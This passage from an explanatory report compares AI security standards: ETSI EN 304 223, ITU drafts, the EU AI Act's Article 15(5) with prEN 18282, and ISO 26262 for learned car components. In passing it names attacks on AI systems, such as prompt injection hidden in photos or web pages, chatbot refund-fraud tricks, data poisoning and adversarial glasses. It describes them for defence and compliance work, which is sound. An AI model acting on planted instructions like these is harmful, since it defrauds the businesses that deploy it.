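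The retailer must address the risks again whenever it introduces or changes a setting, such as when it raises the chatbot's refund limit from €50 to €500. Developers must also manage the risk from functions that the system doesn't need. If the model accepts images but the chatbot only has to handle text, a customer could hide instructions in a photo of a broken chair. The AI company can't know which functions each client uses, so in practice the retailer will have to turn off image uploads. The retailer may count as a Developer here because it created the chatbot, even if it didn't create the model.

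The retailer may consider cost and its own tolerance for risk when it chooses controls. Two retailers with identical chatbots could therefore set very different refund limits and both conform. If the AI company finds a threat that it can't resolve, it must tell the retailer, which must tell its customers. The notice should describe the risk in detail, though publishing those details could also help attackers.

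Principle 7 matters if the retailer wants to replace the rented model with a free one from the internet. If the free model's maker has published almost nothing about how it was trained, the retailer may still use it but must document its reasons, for example that no other supplier offers a comparable model. It must also assess the risk, add controls, and make the documentation accessible to its customers. Whichever model it chooses, the retailer must run evaluations again rather than rely only on the maker's published results, though these evaluations may still miss a backdoor.

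The retailer must also tell customers before it updates the model. The AI company must notify the retailer of security updates, but early access to a new model and the option to stay on a particular version are only recommendations. If the AI company replaces its model overnight, the retailer can't warn customers in time. Agreeing on a notice period in the contract would be safer.

Under Principle 9, the AI company must test the model before releasing it, and the retailer must test the chatbot before customers can use it. The AI company should share its findings and check that nobody can use the model's answers to reconstruct secret parts of the model or its training data, or to gain unintended influence over the system.

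Suppose the retailer's testers try 200 ways to get a refund without returning anything, and six of them work. EN 304 223 contains no pass mark, so the retailer has to decide whether six is acceptable. The 3% success rate may be misleading, because a fraudster who finds one of the six tricks can use it repeatedly.

Once the chatbot is running, Principle 12 requires the retailer to log what users and the system do. A useful log would contain the customer's message, the order that the model looked up and any refund it issued. The standard recommends analysing the logs but doesn't require it. If somebody posts a trick for getting refunds from the chatbot online and refunds triple within a week, the retailer could still conform to the standard without having read the logs that record the fraud.

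Developers and Operators should also monitor the internal states of their systems where this would help, and watch for gradual changes in performance that could affect security. A retailer that rents a model normally sees only its answers, so only the AI company could monitor the model's internal states.

### What an assessor can check

ETSI has written two companion documents for companies applying the standard and for the people who assess them. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the technical report TR 104 128, gives scenarios and examples of practical solutions. ETSI wrote it for the earlier specification, TS 104 223, but its numbered entries match all 72 provisions in the European Standard, with an average of about three-quarters of a page on each. The guide contains no requirements, so a company can meet a provision in a way that differs from the examples.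 Its introduction is almost identical to the one Sotiropoulos wrote for the British code, which suggests that ETSI adapted the British guide along with the code.

The other companion document is TS 104 216, on how to evaluate AI systems against EN 304 223. According to Wired-Gov, it was still in development in January 2026. The wording of EN 304 223 makes some of its provisions much easier to assess than others.

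| Requirement in EN 304 223 | What an assessor could check | What is left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Release hashes for shared model components | Recalculate the hashes and compare them | Whether the model was sound in the first place |
| Publish a "clear and accessible" policy for reporting vulnerabilities | Find the policy on the company's website | Whether an outsider could follow it |
| Test the system before deployment | Find a test report that is older than the launch | Whether the tests were hard enough |
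| Log system and user actions | Hold a few conversations and look for them in the log | How much detail an investigator would need |
| Give confidential model weights "proportionate" protection | See who has access to the weights | How much protection is proportionate |
| Design the system to withstand attacks | Try known attacks | How many may succeed |

Assessors can therefore confirm fairly reliably that a company has documents, procedures and records, but they have much less basis for judging whether the model is secure. Two competent assessors could try the same attacks on the same chatbot and disagree about the result. A buyer who wants more assurance about security could write a more specific test into the contract, such as a list of attacks and the highest acceptable success rate for each.

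An assessment can also go out of date when the Developer retrains the model. In January 2026, ETSI (2026) announced TS 104 008, a specification for automated and continuous assessment, arguing that audits at a single point in time "are no longer sufficient". The specification covers quality, safety and transparency as well as security. Automation should work well for checks like comparing hashes, but it can't determine what protection is proportionate.

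In June, ETSI (2026) added TS 104 033, which sets security requirements for the computing platforms on which companies train and run models. Security World Market's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* describes a planned technical report, TR 104 159, that will apply the 13 principles to generative AI. Its subjects include deepfakes, misinformation and copyright, which go well beyond protecting a model against attack.

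The AI Standards Hub expects organisations to use EN 304 223 in procurement and audits. Some public bodies already refer to ETSI's work. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre links ETSI's guidelines to CyFun, a general cybersecurity framework, in its guidance for government departments. NCSC-IE (2026) also works through an example of a department building a chatbot to give citizens information, much like the furniture retailer's chatbot.

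### The ITU's question on AI security

Study Group 17 writes the ITU's security standards. It divides its work into "Questions", which are standing topics with their own groups of experts, and Question 16 is about AI security. ITU's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) security* distinguishes four parts of the subject:

- *Security of AI* means protecting AI systems, for instance against model poisoning.
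- *Security through AI* means using AI to protect something else, such as a network.
- *Security against misuse* deals with criminals who use AI in their attacks.
- *Security in AI-enabled applications* concerns risks that arise when a particular sector, such as healthcare or transport, adopts AI.

The experts are also exploring a layered model for AI agents, similar to the OSI model of computer networks. A separate "control plane" would authorise an agent's actions depending on the context.

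South Korea and China submitted about 151 of the 221 written contributions to the ITU study group's June meeting, which had 410 participants from 54 countries, according to ITU's *Executive Summary* (2026). The UK submitted 18.5 and the US one, with joint contributions divided among the countries involved. The supporters of the drafts on AI systems, federated learning and generative AI are also Korean and Chinese ministries, companies and research institutions, whereas ETSI's standard began as a British text.

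### The drafts on AI systems, federated learning and generative AI

Draft Recommendation X.2211 is the closest of the three to ETSI's standard. According to ITU's *Security requirements for artificial intelligence systems* (2023), it contains detailed requirements for countering threats throughout an AI system's life cycle, meant to supplement the high-level mitigations in ISO/IEC 27090, a document on AI security. The draft divides the life cycle into six stages, from planning and data preparation to operation and maintenance. It has no separate stage for the end of a system's life, which ETSI includes as one of its five phases.

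X.2212 covers federated learning, which hospitals could use to train a shared model on their X-rays without handing over the images. Sharing the model's parameters allows new attacks, including model poisoning, which is part of NIST's taxonomy.

ITU's *Security requirements and measures of federated machine learning* (2024) also mentions "free-riding" during training. One hospital could skip training, send back the model it received with a few random changes, and still get the finished version. The other four would then rely on a model that had learned from fewer patients than they thought. Free-riding doesn't fit easily under any of NIST's attacker goals, because a free rider wants the model to work and doesn't need to learn anyone's secrets.

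X.2213 gives guidelines for services built on generative AI, such as the retailer's chatbot. ITU's *Security guidelines for generative artificial intelligence application service* (2024) lists risks including prompt injection, jailbreaks, supply-chain attacks and hallucinations, the last of which NIST's taxonomy leaves out. A retailer might prefer the ITU's wider list, since it has to deal with a wrong refund whether a fraudster or the model caused it. A different group of experts, under Question 7, is responsible for this draft.

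In June 2026, Study Group 17 also agreed on a technical report with guidelines for benchmarking the security of foundation models, the large general models that other companies adapt to their own purposes. Such benchmarks could supply the kind of measurement that EN 304 223 lacks, but they would probably have the same weaknesses as the public tests that NIST discusses.

The ITU's list of planned work has grown quickly. At the June meeting, the study group started 71 new projects, 18 of them under Question 16. Many concern AI agents, including their data and the software that coordinates them. One is a report on security threats in OpenClaw, a framework for building agents.

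### "Determined" is not "approved"

The ITU describes X.2211, X.2212 and X.2213 as "determined", which is a stage before adoption. Under the procedure in ITU (2024), a draft is determined when a study group or one of its working parties considers it mature enough to begin the approval process. The ITU then asks its member states whether they agree, and at least 70% of the replies must be in favour. The draft then returns to a meeting of the study group, which can approve it only if no delegation opposes it. A delegation with doubts can abstain, record a reservation or ask for up to four more weeks.

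Drafts can fail at this stage. In June 2026, the study group approved ten determined drafts but not X.2210, on digital watermarking.

ITU's list of drafts under approval gives 10 June 2026 as the date of determination for all three AI drafts, but according to the summary of the June meeting, a working party had already determined X.2213 on 2 April. The ITU has since asked its member states for their views. Its *Circulars* up to late November include this request but no notice of approval, and all three drafts were still on the list on 2 December. The study group's next chance to approve them is probably its plenary meeting in January 2027.

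Until then, companies have little reason to write the drafts into contracts. They may not be able to read them, since ITU (2026) restricts the determined text of X.2211 to people with an ITU account, and the other two have the same restriction. Anyone can download ETSI's standard for free.

| ITU document | Subject | Secures machine learning, or uses it for security? | Status on 2 December 2026 |
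|---|---|---|---|
| X.2211 | AI systems | Secures it | Determined |
| X.2212 | Federated learning | Secures it | Determined |
| X.2213 | Generative AI services | Secures it | Determined |
| Technical report XSTR.AI-GSB | Security benchmarks for foundation models | Helps test its security | Agreed in June 2026; contains no requirements |
| X.1753 | Data security in large data systems | Uses it | Approved in December 2025 |

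### Machine learning as a security tool

X.1753 is the only Recommendation in the table that the ITU has approved (*TSB Circular 97*, 2025). Titled *Guidelines for data security using machine learning in big data infrastructure*, it explains how organisations can use machine learning to protect their data, not how to protect machine learning itself. CADE's *ITU standard outlines how machine learning can strengthen data security* gives examples such as finding sensitive records, detecting abnormal user behaviour and adjusting security settings as risks change.

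Study Group 17 is doing similar work. Its draft X.2214, which it has also determined but not approved, describes how AI can help check whether an app's use of data matches its privacy policy. Question 16 covers both X.2214 and X.2211, so readers can't tell from the label "AI security" which kind of standard a document is.

A model that protects data can itself be attacked. Suppose a bank uses one to detect employees who download unusually many customer files, and the model keeps learning from recent activity. An employee who downloads slightly more each week could teach it that large downloads are normal, which is a form of data poisoning. CADE lists reliable data and explainable decisions among the general principles in X.1753, but mentions no measures against attacks on the model. The bank would need another document for those. Under EN 304 223, for example, it should examine its logs for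 signs of poisoning and must clean the data again whenever the model learns from new activity.

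## How does EU law give AI security standards legal weight?

Companies need to follow ETSI's EN 304 223 only if a customer asks for it, but the EU's AI Act makes resistance to attack a legal duty for some AI systems. Companies can more easily show that they have met this duty if they follow certain standards. CEN and CENELEC are writing the standard meant for it, prEN 18282, which was still a draft European Standard (marked by the prefix "prEN") at the start of December 2026.

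### What Article 15(5) requires

Article 15 applies only to "high-risk" systems, which are of two kinds. The first is safety components of products, such as lifts, that are regulated under the laws listed in Annex I. The second is systems with uses listed in Annex III, which include screening job applications and identifying people at a distance by their faces. The furniture retailer's chatbot would probably not be high-risk.

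The summary in the European Commission's *Article 15* calls for an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to be able to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit weaknesses and change the systems' use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. These measures must suit the circumstances and the risks.

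The fifth item is odd because a flaw is not an attack until somebody exploits it. The list leaves out prompt injection and attacks on availability, such as inputs that slow a model down. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before language models were in wide use, which may explain why prompt injection is missing. The general duty probably covers both, since an injected instruction alters the output and a slow model performs worse.

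It is less clear whether a jailbreak comes from an "unauthorised third party", because the person behind it is the system's own user, who may use the system but not in that way. A job applicant who hides keywords in a CV raises the same question.

According to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), machine learning researchers study unwanted changes in a model's output as robustness problems, whether or not an adversary caused them. Under the Act, a provider that tests a camera against both snow and adversarial stickers will need the two sets of results for different legal requirements.

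### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a month before then the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

Late standards were one of the reasons. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025, and later extended the deadline to August 2025. The two bodies missed both deadlines, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which the Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026.

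Systems already on the market get more time, and some may never have to comply. If a company sells the first copy of a CV-screening system in November 2027, it can go on selling the same type and model for years without meeting Article 15, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The condition on design changes could discourage security improvements, because a provider that retrains its model to remove a newly discovered weakness might trigger all the high-risk duties at once if regulators regard retraining as a significant change.

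### How a standard earns the presumption

Article 15(5) sets no test or pass mark, so providers have to work out what is "appropriate". Harmonised standards are supposed to help. Under Article 40, a system that conforms to one is presumed to meet the Act's requirements "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. An authority can rebut the presumption only by showing where the system falls short. A provider that hasn't followed such a standard has to make the whole case for its measures itself.

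Some EU product laws also let manufacturers that have applied harmonised standards assess their own products instead of having an outside body do it. Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps this option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover all of the Act's requirements for such systems, including cybersecurity.

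The first AI Act standard to carry a presumption of conformity is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Because the standard covers how a company organises its work, following it gives no presumption that the company's model can withstand an attack.

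ETSI's EN 304 223 deals with attacks but gives no presumption of conformity. A harmonised standard needs a request from the European Commission, which sent its request on high-risk AI to CEN and CENELEC. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, each cited standard also has an annex that maps the law's requirements to the standard's clauses. A provider can still use tests done under EN 304 223 as evidence, but an authority doesn't have to accept them as sufficient.

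Two other routes don't depend on CEN and CENELEC finishing their AI standards. One is for the Commission to write "common specifications" itself, under the conditions in the European Commission's *Article 41*. The other is the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements. A high-risk system that meets that law's requirements is deemed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. A declaration that covered only passwords and software updates presumably wouldn't show whether the model resists adversarial examples. The first standard for that law came out only on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

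### From circumstances to measures

CEN and CENELEC wrote prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), to support Article 15(5), and its scope repeats much of the article's wording. The draft leaves out the conventional security of networks and servers, which takes up much of EN 304 223, so a company may well want both documents.

Suppose a company sells software that searches recorded video for a suspect's face, and the police use it. The draft's clauses would lead the company through the following steps:

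1. *Circumstances.* The company describes where and how the police use the system, and which assets need protection, such as the model's weights and the database of reference photographs. The draft distinguishes "circumstances", which are short-term and situational, from the "environment", which is structural and long-term. A dark evening would be a circumstance and the position of the cameras part of the environment.
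2. *Vulnerabilities.* It looks for weaknesses specific to AI. The model might rely heavily on the area around the eyes.
3. *Threats.* It asks who could exploit them. A suspect could wear glasses with a printed pattern designed to mislead the model.
4. *Risks.* It combines the probability of an incident with the size of the loss or disruption.
5. *Measures.* It chooses safeguards, tests them and documents the result.

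The fourth step is likely to be the hardest because, as with DIN's procedure, nobody has good figures for how often such attacks occur. The draft's results are meant to feed into the provider's overall risk management process, and the draft doesn't set up one of its own. The overall process is the subject of another unfinished standard, prEN 18228, listed by Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

For the fifth step, the draft gives each of the five items in Article 15(5) the same five headings (prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control), which makes a grid of 25 cells. The table matches each row with the closest class in NIST's taxonomy and the test in the draft with the best-fitting title.

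| Row in prEN 18282 | Closest class in NIST's taxonomy (NISTAML) | Test in prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | .013 | Poisoning resistance testing |
| Model poisoning | .011, .026 or .051 | Poisoning resistance testing |
| Adversarial attacks or model evasion | .022, or .025 if black-box | Adversarial testing |
| Confidentiality attacks | Privacy group, such as .031 and .033 | Confidentiality testing |
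| Model flaws | None | Model or algorithm exploitation testing |

The draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection, but its clause on threats to generative models is at most a page long and has no separate headings for prevention, detection and so on. The draft uses all of these headings for model flaws, which the Act names. A provider that screens job applications with a language model would therefore find the least structured guidance on what may be its most likely attack.

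### Working through evasion

The clause on evasion runs to about two pages. For the face search software, the five headings could lead to measures like these:

- *Prevent*: the company uses adversarial training, with pictures of faces in patterned glasses.
- *Detect*: a second program flags faces with unusual patterns. The draft counts both attempted and successful attacks as things to detect.
- *Respond*: the system sends flagged footage to an officer trained in comparing faces.
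- *Resolve*: after a successful attack, the company retrains the model, and the police search their older footage again for people wearing the same glasses.
- *Control*: the police don't arrest anyone on the strength of a match alone. The draft defines a control as a measure to limit, contain or manage the consequences of an attack over time.

The last measure helps against only one of the two errors the glasses can cause. If the model mistakes the suspect for somebody else, an officer who checks the match may notice. If the model fails to find the suspect, there is no match to check, so the company would have to rely on the other four measures, and "respond" does nothing unless "detect" has worked.

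The draft then calls for tests. It breaks down only adversarial testing further, into choosing the relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and stating what the attacker knows. The attacker's knowledge can change the failure rate. Suppose testers run 500 trials in which they film volunteers wearing patterned glasses. The system misses the wearer in 20 trials (4%) if the designer of the glasses knew nothing about the model, but in 300 (60%) if the designer had its weights.

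The draft also has a clause on "life cycle triggers", meaning events that call for testing. Retraining would be an obvious one.

### Who sets the pass mark?

According to its scope, prEN 18282 provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. A principle in the introduction seems to conflict with this, because it lets providers use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if they can justify the alternatives in the technical documentation.

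These two statements are compatible if the standard sets the required result and lets the provider choose how to achieve it. For example, it could require that no more than 5% of attacks with patterned glasses succeed, and let the provider decide whether to retrain the model or add a second one. The principle would then be sensible, because defences that work for small image classifiers may be too expensive for large models, and better ones may appear. But if the provider also sets the 5% limit, the criteria aren't objective in any useful sense.

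The provider will probably choose the pass mark. The draft's clause on acceptance criteria shares a page with two kinds of test and the start of the documentation requirements. That leaves little room for separate thresholds for lifts, CV screening and face recognition, and a single threshold for all three would make no sense. The draft also has a clause on risk acceptance, and its results feed into the provider's own risk management. Its criteria therefore probably concern the procedure, such as whether the provider defined a pass mark, ran the tests and explained the outcome.

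The lack of a pass mark in prEN 18282 is defensible, because a figure like 5% means little until someone specifies the attack, the attacker's knowledge and the harm from a failure. But it matters more than in EN 304 223, which has no pass mark either, because once the Commission cites prEN 18282, a company that set itself a lenient mark could argue that it followed the standard and is presumed to comply. An authority would then have to challenge the company's justification for the mark, not just point to the number of successful attacks. The draft ISO/IEC standard on statistical tests of robustness offers a partial remedy by requiring developers to set and justify their thresholds before they see any results.

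### Definitions borrowed from ISO/IEC 27090

prEN 18282 has no normative references, meaning that nobody has to follow another document in order to conform to it. It does borrow definitions. The one for data poisoning comes, with changes, from ISO/IEC 27090, an international guidance document on security threats to AI systems. In May 2026 that document was itself still a Draft International Standard, the stage at which national bodies vote on the text. The two definitions could therefore drift apart, though this wouldn't affect the legal weight of the European standard.

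The borrowed definition of data poisoning is wider than NIST's, which covers only training. The European draft also includes poisoned data that a model uses "during inference or retrieval processes", so the hotel page with hidden instructions for AI assistants could count as both data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. A provider looking for measures against data poisoning would find five headings, while one looking for measures against indirect prompt injection would find the single page on generative AI.

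The draft has the opposite problem with evasion. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which may exclude large stickers and cropped pictures. But its term "model evasion" covers any attack that alters correct behaviour on specific inputs, which would include most backdoors.

A note to the definition of data poisoning also looks like a mistake. It refers to the term "data manipulation" in ISO/IEC 19761, a standard for measuring the size of software, where the term just means processing data and has nothing to do with attacks.

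### Publication without a formal vote

National bodies normally vote on a European Standard during the public enquiry and again after the committee has revised the text. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC allowed AI Act standards to skip the second vote if the enquiry is positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that the committee will then deal with any comments in the next version of the standard, which it will begin to prepare as soon as the current one is published. An error pointed out during the enquiry, such as the note about data manipulation, could therefore stay in a text that has legal effect.

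The boards also asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups saw them again. They called the measures exceptional and temporary, and aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC argue that the process remains inclusive because the enquiry is still open to everyone. It is, but a comment has less influence if it can't change the text until the next edition. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

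The enquiry on prEN 18282 opened on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the planned date in iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN 18282*. The Serbian standards body's entry, *naSRPS EN 18282:2026* (ISS, 2026), gives 6 July as the closing date, while DIN (2026) took comments in Germany until 15 July. CEN and CENELEC do not seem to have announced the result. It is unclear whether they will skip the formal vote, since the Lithuanian entry for CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) still lists one among the later stages.

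In mid-November, StandICT.eu's standards catalogue still listed prEN 18282 as a draft. iTeh's entry gives a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027. EN 18286 was cited in the Official Journal about three months after its adoption. At the same pace, prEN 18282 would gain legal effect in mid-April 2027, about seven and a half months before the duties of providers of Annex III systems begin. That is a short time for a company that has to retrain and retest a model, and every previous deadline for these standards has slipped.

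### Why cars largely fall outside

Article 15(5) covers adversarial examples, such as a sticker that makes a camera misread a stop sign, but it doesn't apply to a car's camera system. The Act's requirements apply to high-risk AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. Section B includes cars, trains and aircraft, which already had their own approval systems.

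Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI in Section B products from most of the Act. Apart from some conditional rules on supervised test programmes, only three parts apply: the classification rule in Article 6(1), a new Article 60a on testing in real-world conditions, and Articles 102 to 112. Articles 15 and 40 do not apply, so a carmaker has no duty under Article 15(5), and following prEN 18282 would give it no presumption of conformity, even after the Commission cites the standard.

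The Act affects cars indirectly, through vehicle type approval. It amends two of the EU's main regulations on approving vehicles, 2018/858 and 2019/2144, as shown by its full title in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Since 27 July 2026, the Commission has had to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components under those regulations. According to the recitals of the omnibus, such rules are expected to incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 "in due course", but the recitals set no date for cars. The duty to "take into account" also leaves the Commission some freedom, and it might decide that the existing rules on vehicle cybersecurity are already sufficient.

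Article 2(2) covers only systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. A camera that tries to recognise a driver's emotions could instead be high-risk because Annex III lists emotion recognition. Article 15(5) could then apply to that camera but not to the one that reads road signs.

The omnibus also moved machinery, such as a driverless forklift, to Section B, but it treats machinery more strictly than cars. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a manufacturer that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards will be presumed to meet the corresponding machinery requirements. A cited version of prEN 18282 could therefore help the forklift's maker in a dispute over a poisoned pedestrian detector, but not a carmaker that uses the same detector.

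## How does ISO 26262 work, and where do learned components not fit?

The AI Act leaves car safety largely to other rules, and the car industry relies on ISO 26262 for malfunctions in vehicle electronics. The standard adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for the functional safety of electronics, to road vehicles. The 2018 edition replaced the 2011 edition and added trucks, buses and motorcycles. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) and the working draft of its *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* for a third edition both exclude a system's "nominal performance", meaning how well it works when nothing is broken.

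### From a function to a tested car

Engineers who follow ISO 26262 work in the shape of a V. On the way down they break safety requirements into smaller and more technical ones, and on the way up they test the finished parts against the requirements of the same level. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, describes the main steps. For a system that brakes automatically in an emergency, they might look like this:

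1. *Item definition.* The engineers describe what the system does for the car as a whole, such as braking when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. They also describe its limits and its connections to the driver and other systems. They leave open which chips or programs will do the work.
2. *Hazard analysis and risk assessment.* They list possible malfunctions, consider each in different driving situations and rate the danger.
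3. *Safety goals.* For each dangerous combination they set a goal, for example that the car must not brake hard without cause.
4. *Safety requirements.* They work out how to achieve the goals. One requirement could be to detect a broken camera, switch the function off and warn the driver. They then turn it into technical requirements for particular hardware and software.
5. *Development and matching tests.* They build the hardware and write the software. They test single software units against their designs, the assembled software against its safety requirements, and finally the vehicle against the safety goals.

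The results go into an assurance argument, which should let an assessor trace each hazard to the parts of the system that prevent it.

The risk rating determines how strict the later steps have to be. Engineers rate severity from S1 to S3, exposure to the driving situation from E1 to E4, and controllability from C1 to C3. The top ratings mean fatal injuries (S3), very frequent exposure (E4), and a situation that is difficult or impossible to control (C3). Engineers then add the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Hazards with lower sums need only ordinary quality management, as do hazards with any rating of zero, for instance because nobody would get hurt.

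Of the 36 combinations of non-zero ratings, only one leads to ASIL D, three lead to C, six to B and eight to A. The other 18 need no ASIL. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives examples: an airbag that inflates without a crash gets a D, failed brake lights get a B, and the failure of the rear lights on both sides gets an A.

A requirement inherits the highest ASIL of the goals it serves. Engineers can sometimes lower the ASIL by splitting the requirement between two redundant parts, provided the parts are sufficiently independent and each can meet the requirement alone.

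### Two ways an emergency brake can do harm

An automatic emergency brake can fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it can brake needlessly and cause a rear-end collision. The ratings below are illustrative and borrow two rules of thumb from *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models rate such hazards: S3 for any danger to a pedestrian, and E4 for driving in town or on a highway. The thresholds for the other ratings come from *A Simulation-Based Methodology for Aiding Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Hazard Analysis* (Sini and Violante, 2020). There, a driver with at least four seconds before the collision can generally control the situation (C1), while one with less than three cannot (C3). A rear-end collision is rated S3 at a speed difference of 36 km/h or more, and S1 between 21 and 26 km/h.

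| Malfunction | Situation | S | E | C | Sum | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No braking for a pedestrian | In town, pedestrian in view for five seconds | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | B |
| No braking for a pedestrian | In town, pedestrian steps out one second ahead | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
| Braking without cause | Highway, close follower hits the car at 50 km/h | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
| Braking without cause | In town, close follower hits the car at 25 km/h | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | B |

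In the last two rows, the driver at risk is in the vehicle behind and has no control over the faulty brake. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes rear-end collisions from unintended braking as neither generally controllable nor inherently harmless. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) also lists sudden full braking in a convoy as a cause of such collisions.

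Failing to brake and braking unnecessarily can both reach ASIL D. This matters for a learned detector because reducing one malfunction often increases the other. If developers lower the confidence required for braking, the detector will miss fewer pedestrians, but the car will brake more often for shadows.

The ratings depend heavily on judgement. If the engineers described the second situation narrowly, as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van", they might rate exposure E2 instead of E4, and the ASIL would drop from D to B. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) quotes the observation that carmakers are always "driven towards lower ASIL values", because these reduce development costs. Sini and Violante report that different groups of engineers have rated the same safety goal differently, and that some changed their minds about earlier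 ratings. Language models do not yet offer an easy solution. In *SAFARI*, a few fixed rules assigned ASILs better than 5 of the 18 model configurations did.

To make ratings more repeatable, Sini and Violante simulated an emergency brake that fails without warning while the driver does nothing. They used 12 standard test scenarios with another car ahead, and did not consider braking without cause. Seven scenarios were rated ASIL B, one A and one D, and three needed no ASIL. In the D scenario, the car ahead braked hard from only 12 metres away. Sini and Violante treated this as misuse because the driver had followed too closely, and gave the safety goal a B. That rating seems lenient, since drivers often follow too closely.

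Automation tends to raise the ratings. Schildbach expects most hazards in automated vehicles to be rated C3, since there may be nobody on board who can take over. The seven scenarios rated B all had S3, E4 and C1, so without a driver they would all become D. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes collecting more evidence for the controllability rating, for instance by studying how predictable the vehicle is to observers.

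### Broken chips and wrong programs

ISO 26262 treats hardware and software differently. Hardware can fail at random, because a chip wears out or a memory cell flips. Engineers can estimate how often this happens, so the standard sets numerical targets in failures per billion hours (FIT). For random hardware failures that violate a safety goal, Schildbach gives the target as 10 FIT for ASIL D and 100 FIT for ASIL C and B. If a million cars each drive 400 hours a year, 10 FIT allows about four such failures a year across the fleet. Engineers divide the 10 FIT among the parts, so if the processor accounts for 3, 7 are left for everything else.

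Software doesn't wear out. A coding mistake that makes a car brake at the wrong moment will do so in every copy of the program, whenever the same conditions occur. Adding a second copy doesn't help, and even versions written by independent teams are likely to contain the same errors. Testers also can't try every input. ISO 26262 therefore sets no failure target for newly written software. Part 6, on software development, prescribes working methods, and it highly recommends more of them at higher ASILs. For example, the only error-handling method it highly recommends for ASIL C is giving up less important functions to protect safety. For ASIL D, it also highly recommends independent redundancy.

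Developers can bypass this process if they show that existing software is "proven in use". For ASIL D, it must have caused less than one incident per billion hours. The million cars would need two and a half years to drive a billion hours, and strictly speaking nobody may change the software during that time. This route is therefore of little use for a network that its supplier retrains every few months.

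A neural network fits neither category well. It is software, and the same picture normally produces the same mistake. But its developers measure its quality mainly by an error rate, as if it were hardware, and the rate is far too high for a hardware target. Suppose a detector processes 30 pictures a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong. It makes about 11 errors an hour, roughly a billion times the rate of 10 FIT. Most of these errors will be harmless because the system can compare successive pictures, but the detector may miss a pedestrian in an unusual coat in every picture.

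The rules for software don't allow for an error rate. Unit tests must show that a component meets its specification. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) conclude in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that developers must treat every failed test as serious and assess it carefully, whatever the ASIL. A detector that fails on 2% of 50,000 test pictures would therefore need 1,000 assessments. Programmers can correct their code for each known failure, but retraining a network may fix some failures and cause others.

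### Four assumptions behind Part 6

The methods in Part 6 suit components that people have completely specified and then programmed. Neural networks violate four of the assumptions behind these methods.

*A complete specification.* The best-known difficulty is that "pedestrian" has no full definition, and a training set is not a substitute for one. The rule "brake if an obstacle is closer than the stopping distance" covers an unlimited number of cases, while a million labelled pictures give the right answer only for those pictures. They may include few of the rare situations that matter most for safety, and streets change after the pictures are taken.

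Salay and Czarnecki suggest that developers at least write down partial specifications. One kind gives a sufficient condition, for example that any standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs is a pedestrian. This leaves out someone in a wheelchair, and a program that checks it would need definitions of "arm" and "leg", which are no easier to write than a definition of "pedestrian". Another kind describes changes that must not affect the answer, such as moving a pedestrian one pixel to the right or adding snow. These are easier to test, because developers only have to compare the answers before and after the change.

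The design should be traceable, so that an assessor can follow a safety goal down to the component that implements it. In ordinary code, somebody can point to the lines that calculate the stopping distance. A large neural network may have hundreds of millions of weights, and none of them belongs to a particular requirement. The problem is worst for "end-to-end" networks, which turn camera images directly into steering commands and have no separate lane detector or route planner to examine. Researchers might find parts of such a network that do these jobs, but *An Analysis of ISO 26262* notes that the structure can change arbitrarily when developers retrain the network on slightly different data.

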